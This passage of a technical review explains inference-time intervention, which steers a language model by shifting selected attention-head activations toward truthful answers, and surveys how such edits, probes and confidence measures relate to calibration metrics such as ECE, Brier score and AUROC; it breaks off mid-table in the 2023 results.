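# Steering language models through their attention heads, and what this does to truthfulness and calibration

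## Attention heads, activation edits and calibrated confidence

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. One such method, inference-time intervention (ITI), adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few attention heads each time the model generates a token. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models answer truthfully on questions about which many people hold false beliefs. Later researchers have asked whether such edits also improve a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

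Editing activations requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not provide. Most steering experiments therefore use open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, which anyone can download, and their results may not hold for larger models. Researchers can often measure calibration from a model's answers alone, so calibration studies also include the largest models.

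### What a layer adds up

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds the result of its computation to the vector instead of replacing it. People therefore call the running vector the residual stream, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

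Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the current token, a head computes a weight for every token so far, gathers information from their residual streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the outcome to the current token's stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the attention part of a layer as the sum of its heads. A feed-forward block then processes each token on its own and adds its output too. If $x$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $a_h$ is the vector that head $h$ computes, then

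$$u = x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_h\,a_h, \qquad x' = u + \mathrm{FF}(u).$$

The head's activation, $a_h$, is a short vector containing what the head has gathered. The weight matrix $Q_h$ converts it to the full width of the stream, $\mathrm{FF}$ is the feed-forward block, and $x'$ goes on to the next layer. (Real models also normalise the vectors before each step, but this doesn't change the idea.) In LLaMA-7B, the model that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each of a layer's 32 heads has an activation of 128 numbers.

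### Changing an activation during generation

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to one head's activation. The edit is small in the sense that $Q_h$ is linear, so the stream receives an extra $Q_h v$, and the other heads in that layer contribute exactly what they did before. But the feed-forward block and all later layers are nonlinear and now compute from a changed stream, so nobody can work out the final effect from $v$ alone. Li and colleagues don't claim to understand these later effects. They choose heads and directions by training probes, small classifiers that predict from an activation whether an answer is true. They then repeat the addition for every token the model generates, scaling its strength to how much the activation normally varies.

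Prompting also changes activations, but only through the input text, and the prompt writer cannot choose which heads it affects. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the change lasts until someone retrains the model or restores the old weights. A researcher can remove an activation edit by no longer adding the vector, or vary its strength from one request to the next. These approaches can also be combined. Li and colleagues used ITI together with prompts that contained worked examples, and on models already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

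Temperature scaling is the comparison that matters most for calibration. It leaves the whole network alone and rescales the probabilities that come out. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, write it as

$$\tilde p_i \propto p_i^{\,\beta},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $\beta$ is a single number that one fits on questions with known answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, a 90/10 split between two options becomes 75/25 and a 60/40 split becomes about 55/45. The favourite option stays the favourite, so a model that always gives its favourite is right exactly as often as before.

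An activation edit can change the model's answer, its confidence, or both. A drop in calibration error after steering might therefore mean that the model answers better, or that it makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Calibration error alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If the only goal is to match confidence to accuracy, a steering method has to beat a one-parameter correction that takes almost no compute.

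### Where the confidence number comes from

Token-probability confidence is calculated directly from the model's output probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the position of the answer letter, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the highest as the confidence. For longer answers, the usual method multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens and adjusts for length, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. This score measures how likely that exact wording was. If a model can state the same fact in five ways, the probability is spread over all five, so the score for any one wording understates the model's confidence in the fact.

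Some researchers prefer entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over the options. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) compared several versions on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Moore and colleagues like such measures because computing them requires no extra generation, so a control system could use them while the model is still writing.

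Verbalised confidence is what a model writes when prompted to say how sure it is, such as "73%" or "fairly confident". It requires no access to the model's internals, which is why studies of closed commercial models rely on it. It also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with three ways of asking: for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing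 whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the same model passed on 27% of the questions for which it had given a number of 90 or more.

The remaining option is to measure agreement among repeated samples. Researchers put the same question to the model several times with random sampling, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence estimate. Ten samples require ten generations, and for free-text answers researchers also have to decide when two wordings mean the same thing. Agreement can also be high when the answer is wrong, because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it in every sample.

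These numbers can differ widely for the same model and the same questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared two of them across seven models on AfriMMLU, a knowledge test in African languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points for stated confidence and 43 for token probabilities, while in English the two gaps were about equal. In 2023 Tian and colleagues had found the reverse for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models of the time, with stated confidence often having half the calibration error of the models' own probabilities. That finding is now dated. Also, commercial models mostly did not reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question, which means they were comparing stated confidence with what this report calls sample agreement.

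### Calibration and discrimination

Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, for $N$ answers in all. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ answers, it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then averages the gaps by bin size:

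$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|.$$

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence and the outcome. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, with the sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

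Lower is better for all of these. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.30 to the NLL sum. At 99% confidence it adds 0.98 and 4.61, so NLL penalises near-certain errors much more heavily. People also minimise NLL when they fit a temperature. The Brier score and NLL are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

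AUROC instead measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model whose confidence was 0.02 on every right answer and 0.01 on every wrong one would score 1.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first bin is off by 0.20 and the second by 0, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.25 in the first bin and 0.24 in the second, or 0.245 overall. For AUROC, the 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones form 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 70 × 40 = 2,800 of them. Another 70 × 30 + 60 × 40 = 4,500 are ties and count half. The AUROC is therefore (2,800 + 2,250)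 / 9,100, or about 0.555, which is barely better than guessing.

A second model gives the same answers but assigns 65% confidence to every one, which is its overall accuracy. A third divides the answers into the same two groups as the first but assigns 70% confidence where the first assigned 90%.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
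| 65% every time | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 |

The model that always says 65% beats the first model on every measure except AUROC. It is perfectly calibrated, but because it gives every answer the same confidence, it can't help someone who has time to check only half of the answers choose which ones to check. In the last row, relabelling 90% as 70% removed all of the calibration error but left AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. So when a study reports that an intervention reduced ECE, the intervention may have done no more than relabel the confidence levels.

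The Brier score depends on both properties, and a standard decomposition separates them. In the first row, miscalibration adds 0.02, while resolution (how far accuracy in each group departs from overall accuracy) subtracts only 0.0025. Ghosh and colleagues used this decomposition on 842 questions for which they had every confidence signal. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sample agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but sample agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence achieved its low ECE in much the same way as the 65% model, by staying close to the average accuracy, which was 28% on these questions.

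ECE also depends on the choice of bins. On those same 842 questions, a probe's ECE rose from 0.034 with ten bins to 0.050 with fifteen. Small differences in ECE between two methods deserve little weight unless both used the same bins.

### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of what is known comes from outside testers, who mostly measure the confidence that models state in their answers.

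On average, language models are overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. The gap varied strongly with difficulty. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and current age, and had to guess the person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the narrowest range, they put the chance at 34%, when the true chance was under 10%. On easy science trivia, most of the models were underconfident.

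A calibration figure therefore reflects the test as much as the model. Humanity's Last Exam collects expert questions that its makers picked because earlier models failed them. Among the ten most accurate models on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, those with a listed calibration error range from 20 to 57 points. Many older models further down the list exceed 80. The leaderboard uses root-mean-square calibration error, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

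Results were more mixed on an easier test, a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez (2026) gave to models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% right, and its average stated confidence was 98%. Claude Fable 5 also got 97% right, but its average confidence was 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84% right with an average confidence of 98%. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so these gaps are rough estimates.

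ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ran from 0.103 for the best to 0.367 for the worst. Picking one of the four options at random and always saying 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The paper's headline is that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both have a Brier score of 0.103, so that claim is thin. Newer models have not escaped the problem. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found OpenAI's GPT-6 models overconfident when they judged whether a text contained made-up or inconsistent claims.

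Training seems to be part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining on text, but become less so when trained further to follow instructions and please human raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame benchmarks, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. This explains why models answer when they are unsure, but it is less clear that it explains why they then report 98% confidence.

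The gap between calibration and discrimination also appears on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then had it try. After an audit, 87 remained. The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model resolved nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. With hindsight, assigning 10.3% to every problem would have given a Brier score of about 0.093.

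The model's probabilities were too high, but they were still useful to a mathematician deciding where to start, which the same probability for every problem would not have been. Their AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, some of which share a proof method, the AUROC could easily have come out higher or lower. The overconfidence is clear, since the stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions rather than nine.

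## What probes read from attention heads

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers there is. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. For a head with activation $a_h$, Li and colleagues use

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_h \cdot a_h}},$$

where $\theta_h$ is a list of 128 weights, one for each number in the activation. Training adjusts only these weights and leaves the language model alone. A probe this simple can succeed only if true and false examples already lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

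The examples came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth. Each question has about three true answers and four false ones. Li and colleagues joined every answer to its question and ran the resulting 5,918 pairs through LLaMA-7B. They recorded every head's activation at the last token, when the model has processed the whole answer. Then they trained one probe for each of the 1,024 heads on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

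Probes on many heads in every layer scored near chance. The best probe, on head 18 in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the test pairs correctly, while always answering "false" would have scored about 56%. Li and colleagues picked that head using the same test pairs that gave its score, so the figure is slightly inflated, but with about 1,200 test pairs, luck could have added only a few percentage points. The most accurate probes were on heads in the early to middle layers.

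A single probe trained on all the heads together reached 84.4%, barely more than the best head alone. This could mean that one head holds nearly all the information, or that many heads hold the same information. Even within one head, more than one direction carried information about truth, since a second probe forced to be at right angles to the first still beat chance.

Li and colleagues report that probes classify answers correctly about 40 percentage points more often than the model answers questions correctly. They take this gap as a sign that the model holds information about truth that doesn't reach its answers. But the two tasks aren't equally hard. The probe only has to judge a finished answer, and guessing would be right half the time. The model has to produce an answer to a question chosen because it draws out false ones. So the gap doesn't measure how many more questions the model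 could have answered correctly.

### A few heads or many

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, looked for information about calibration in the same place. CORAL itself uses the residual stream, and an appendix tests whether a few heads would have been enough. Miao and colleagues recorded the activations of all 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat at the last token of each option in multiple-choice questions. Their probes had to predict the error in the model's probability,

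$$r = y - p,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the option and $y$ is 1 for a right option and 0 for a wrong one. A right option at 70% gives $r = 0.3$, and a wrong option at 70% gives $r = -0.7$. The probes were small neural networks with four layers, and their score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in $r$ that a probe explains.

No head did well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.022 and a best of 0.085. When Miao and colleagues ranked the heads by score, the top 526, or 55%, made up 80% of the total. The top 48, the number Li and colleagues edited in their main experiments, made up 15.8%. Miao and colleagues conclude that information about calibration is too spread out for edits to a few heads to work.

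Adding up scores treats each head's information as separate. If 500 heads all carried the same weak signal, the sum would count it 500 times, and one head might predict the error nearly as well as all of them. So the 526 figure doesn't show that a predictor needs 526 heads. The signal is also unevenly spread, since an even spread would put only 5% of it in the top 48 heads. The right test is to compare the best head with all heads together, as Li and colleagues did, but the appendix has no such comparison. It has better evidence from the residual stream, where Miao and colleagues compressed the activations to between 1 and 100 dimensions and found that the probes were still improving at 100.

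The choice of target probably explains much of the contrast with Li and colleagues' results. Subtracting $p$ removes whatever the model's own probability already captures. If a head carries information that an answer is right, and the output probability reflects it, that information raises a truth probe's score but not an error probe's. The remaining signal is bound to be weaker. For comparison, 83% accuracy on a balanced yes/no question corresponds roughly to an $R^2$ of 0.44, five times the best head's score in DeepSeek.

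The data differ too. True answers to questions about misconceptions may share a style, such as flatly denying something, which a single head could pick up. The kind of probe can also change the result a lot. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe got 32% right, and a probe with its own attention step got 88%. The attention probe scored 28% when trained on random labels, so it wasn't just memorising. Studies also read the heads at different moments. *COMPASS* (2026) records each head at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The claim that truth is concentrated and calibration is spread out is a guess until someone trains both kinds of probe on the same heads and questions.

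### Estimating confidence from heads

Some researchers use heads to estimate confidence without editing them. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2026) repeated the probing experiment on single steps of a model's written reasoning. Probes on the best heads distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones with up to 85% accuracy, and most of these heads were again in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues then selected as many of the best heads as one layer contains, concatenated their activations, and trained a classifier on the result to output a confidence score.

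Chen and colleagues grouped answers by a preliminary confidence score and used each group's share of right answers as the classifier's training target. This trains the classifier almost directly for low ECE. Targets are normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which pushes a classifier towards extreme values. The last-layer predictor had the same kind of training targets as Chen and colleagues' classifier. The table gives their results for LLaMA2-13B-Chat on question-answering datasets, with ECE first and AUROC second.

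| Dataset | Selected heads | Last layer | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 0.037 / 0.934 | 0.058 / 0.868 | 0.271 / 0.678 | 0.254 / 0.640 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.019 / 0.907 | 0.038 / 0.881 | 0.284 / 0.480 | 0.178 / 0.570 |
| SciQ | 0.018 / 0.937 | 0.052 / 0.897 | 0.223 / 0.949 | 0.194 / 0.784 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.024 / 0.891 | 0.029 / 0.885 | 0.167 / 0.873 | 0.224 / 0.604 |

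The heads beat the last layer on every dataset, though only narrowly on CommonsenseQA. The large ECE gaps between the heads and the other two columns mean less, because nobody had recalibrated those scores. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than the heads did, so a simple rescaling might have fixed most of the token probabilities' calibration error. It could not have done so on TruthfulQA, where their AUROC was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.907 for the heads.

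Other methods need no labelled answers. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, use the attention weights that heads give to earlier tokens rather than the heads' outputs. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1 8B wrongly mentioned a falcon. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Vazhentsev and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, but only in a few heads, and averaging over all the heads in a layer mostly hid it.

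In each layer, their method picks the head that attends most to the previous token. It then updates a running confidence $c_i$ at every token:

$$c_i = \lambda\, s_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i\, c_{i-1}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is the chosen head's weight on the token before it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Uncertainty about one token therefore carries over to the next. The method averages the logarithms of these values over the answer and keeps the score from the most uncertain of the middle layers. Across twelve datasets, it was better on average than fifteen other methods at picking out answers to discard. It added under 1% to the running time, compared with 400% or more for methods that sample repeatedly. Attention may matter less in models trained to follow instructions. For these models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the token probability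 with an entropy score and set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which leaves attention with a weight of only 0.1.

A score averaged over all heads can still predict whether an answer is right. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely each head spreads its attention, as one minus the sum of the squared attention weights. A head that attends to a single token scores 0, and one that splits its attention evenly between two scores 0.5. The plain average of these scores needs no training and predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.736 across five models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It was the best untrained score on the three Qwen3 models, but other scores beat it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B.

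Labels help most when the test questions resemble the training questions. When Ostmeier and colleagues tested a trained probe on new kinds of question, its AUROC was 0.739, no better than their untrained average. Vazhentsev and colleagues likewise found trained methods slightly ahead on familiar data but well behind elsewhere. But methods without labels can miss overconfident errors. On TruthfulQA, most of the wrong answers that Vazhentsev and colleagues' method scored as confident were common misbeliefs. Measuring agreement among repeated samples has the same weakness.

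### Do uncertainty and correctness share components?

If the same parts of a network produce both an answer and the model's confidence in it, changing one will tend to affect the other. Two groups have tested this and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 32 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the last layer's activation at the end of the question. They used the probe's output as a measure of the model's confidence. They then damaged the model in various ways to see whether accuracy and confidence changed together.

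In one test they asked factual questions with the subject's name blanked out, then restored the original activations one location at a time. They predicted that if restoring a location brought the probability of the right answer halfway back, it would bring confidence halfway back too. In most cases this prediction explained over 60% of the variation. It beat a random shuffle of the locations in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question.

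In another test, Teplica and colleagues switched off whole attention layers or feed-forward blocks, one at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy with the change in confidence. The match was looser, with a median $R^2$ of 0.33, but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, removing an early or late feed-forward block can wreck a model's language altogether, which would upset both accuracy and confidence. They also found overlap when they switched off random sets of components. They conclude that the components behind answers and confidence are "largely, albeit not entirely, the same".

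Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, analysed layer activations with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Patel and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on half of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four option probabilities. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and dropped the rest.

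Patel and colleagues compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to find uncertainty features, which were more active when the model was unsure. They compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones to find incorrectness features. Some features appeared in both comparisons. The researchers then suppressed features by setting them to zero, and tested the most useful group on the other half of the questions.

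| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Effect of suppression in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | A single feature cost up to 10.2 points of accuracy |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Almost none |
| Both | 102 | 934 | 55 features together added 1.1 points of accuracy and cut entropy by 75% |

The groups are less distinct than they appear from these counts. When Patel and colleagues split all the questions at the median instead of dropping the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that group, and most of the others moved to "both". They also tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so some incorrectness features may be flukes, and suppressing those would have no effect. Single features often have little effect anyway. When Miao and colleagues removed 300 features from DeepSeek-7B-Chat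 one at a time, ECE changed by an average of 0.01 percentage points.

The 75% drop in entropy that Patel and colleagues count as an improvement made Llama's calibration worse. Average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy only rose from 62% to 63%. With four options, an average entropy of 0.824 means that average confidence was at most about 76%, and an average of 0.205 means it was at least 85%. Overconfidence therefore grew from at most 14 points to at least 22. The features that appeared in both comparisons are still useful for predicting whether an answer is right. Three of them from one layer did so with an AUROC of 0.787, although the entropy of the output, which takes no training, did slightly better at 0.805.

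I don't think the findings conflict much. Teplica and colleagues restored or removed everything at a location, and two distinct features can be in the same layer. The groups also define uncertainty differently. Teplica and colleagues measure it with a probe trained to predict right answers, which ties it to correctness, while Patel and colleagues measure it by the spread of the option probabilities. Teplica and colleagues' restoration test also left out questions on which the model gave the right answer almost no probability. These include the confident errors that define Patel and colleagues' incorrectness features.

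The results agree that at least some of what carries uncertainty also matters for the answer, since suppressing a single uncertainty feature could lower Llama's accuracy by ten points. They differ on whether the overlap is complete enough to rule out changing confidence alone. Suppressing Patel and colleagues' features while monitoring Teplica and colleagues' probe would test this directly.

### What the model uses

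A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how a model produces its answers. It may have picked up something that only correlates with the target, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, or later layers may not use the information it found. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, which is to find the direction with a probe, remove it from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes.

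*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how models represent the broader category that a word belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often easy to recover from the activations, but the directions used to recover it had only weak control over which words the model predicted.

The same problem affects truth probes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe into features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The top 100 of each ranking shared only 12 features, though chance would have given fewer than one.

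Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5% when features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Even the features that controlled the output didn't make it more truthful. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts.

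Li and colleagues found a milder version of this with ITI. The probe's weights give the direction that best separates true from false answers, but shifting activations along that direction improved LLaMA-7B's answers less than shifting them along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

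## Shifting attention heads toward truthful answers

ITI uses those probing results to select the heads whose probes are most accurate. It then shifts each selected head's activations in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true answers. The method requires a few hundred labelled answers, one pass through the model for each answer, and a choice of the number of heads $K$ and the intervention strength $\alpha$.

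### The algorithm

Li and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run each labelled question and answer through the model, and record every head's activation at the last token.
2. Train a probe on each head, rank the heads by accuracy on held-out answers, and keep the top $K$.
3. For each of these heads, average the activations for true answers ($\mu_T$) and for false answers ($\mu_F$). The steering direction runs from the false average to the true one, scaled to length 1:

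$$\theta_h = \frac{\mu_T - \mu_F}{\lVert \mu_T - \mu_F \rVert}.$$

4. Measure how far each recorded activation lies along $\theta_h$, and take the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of these values.
5. While the model writes, add $\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$ to the head's activation at every new token.

Multiplying by $\sigma_h$ lets one value of $\alpha$ work for all the heads, since some heads have much larger activations than others. For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ of the 1,024 heads and $\alpha = 15$.

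With $S$ for the set of chosen heads, the attention part of a layer becomes

$$u = x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_h\,a_h + \sum_{h \in S} Q_h\,(\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h).$$

Nothing in the last sum depends on the text. The matrices $Q_h$ are fixed weights, and $\alpha$, $\sigma_h$ and $\theta_h$ are all known before the model sees a question. The whole edit to a layer is therefore one constant vector,

$$b = \alpha \sum_{h \in S} \sigma_h\, Q_h\,\theta_h,$$

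which anyone can compute once and store as a bias, a vector that the layer always adds to its output. The steered model then runs as fast as the original. The method's code repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*, offers LLaMA models with the edit built in this way, and for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model the stored vectors take up about 0.14 megabytes. Strictly speaking this does change the model's parameters, but deleting the bias undoes it. The stored version also differs slightly from the original method, because a permanent bias acts on the tokens of the prompt as well as on those the model writes.

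The formula applies the same push to every question, whether the model was about to answer it rightly or wrongly. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticises ITI for this because the push can spoil an answer that was already correct. Later methods choose the strength for each question.

### A head with two numbers

Take an imaginary head whose activation has two numbers instead of 128. Suppose that its average is (0.5, 0.2) for true answers and (0.1, −0.1) for false ones. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, so the unit direction is (0.8, 0.6). If the standard deviation along this direction is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 15, the shift is

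$$15 \times 0.5 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) = (6.0,\ 4.5).$$

The two averages are 0.5 apart, so a shift of that length would move the average false answer onto the average true one. With $\alpha = 15$, the shift is fifteen times as long, 7.5, and moves the average false answer to (6.1, 4.4), far beyond any true answer in the data.

Real heads also overshoot by a lot. If the activations for true and false answers both follow bell curves of equal width, a probe accuracy of 83%, the highest of any head in LLaMA-7B, means that the averages are about two standard deviations apart. The other heads separate the groups less well. ITI therefore pushes a head well outside its normal range and holds it there for the whole answer, rather than just moving it from a "false" state to a "true" one. The model can still write sensible text, presumably because the other 976 heads and all the feed-forward blocks still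 add their own output to the residual stream, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### Choosing the direction

Li and colleagues compared four directions on LLaMA-7B, using the best strength they found for each: a random direction, the probe's weights, the difference between averages, and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS needs no labels and searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. The combined score in the table is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

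| Direction | Strength α | Truthful | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Random | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| CCS | 5 | 34.7% | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 15 | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| Difference between averages | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% |

Shifting the heads in a random direction at a strength of 20 barely changed anything, so the gains don't come from merely disturbing them. Using the probe's weights as the direction produced only about a third of the gain from using the difference between averages.

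Part of the reason may be that a probe is trained to separate true answers from false ones, which is a different task from steering. When the activations for both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best separating direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T - \mu_F)$. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of anything that varies a lot within each group. Suppose that in the imaginary head the first number has four times the variance of the second. The probe then divides the first part of the difference by four, and its direction becomes about (0.32, 0.95) instead of (0.8, 0.6). This direction separates the answers better, but it no longer matches the average difference between activations for true and false answers, and the layers that read the head may respond mostly to the part that the probe gives less weight.

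The reverse comparison suggests the same conclusion. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark later used the difference between averages to classify statements. This classifier was less accurate than an ordinary probe on Llama-2-7B and about as accurate on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

### The 2023 results

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the benchmark in *TruthfulQA* (2022). The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "I have no comment" is always truthful. The benchmark scores informativeness separately because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question.

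Lin and colleagues graded free-form answers with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human verdicts. Its verdicts matched human ones on 90% to 96% of the answers from models left out of its training data. Li and colleagues used the same kind of grader and also reported multiple-choice accuracy (MC1). MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the one true answer a higher probability than any false one. Random guessing would score about 22%.

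The first experiment compared ITI with fine-tuning and with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Every method was given the same 5% of the benchmark, about 300 labelled answers. A second experiment applied ITI to Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA to follow instructions. The last column shows cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

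| Model and method | Truthful | Combined score | MC1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% | 2.16 |
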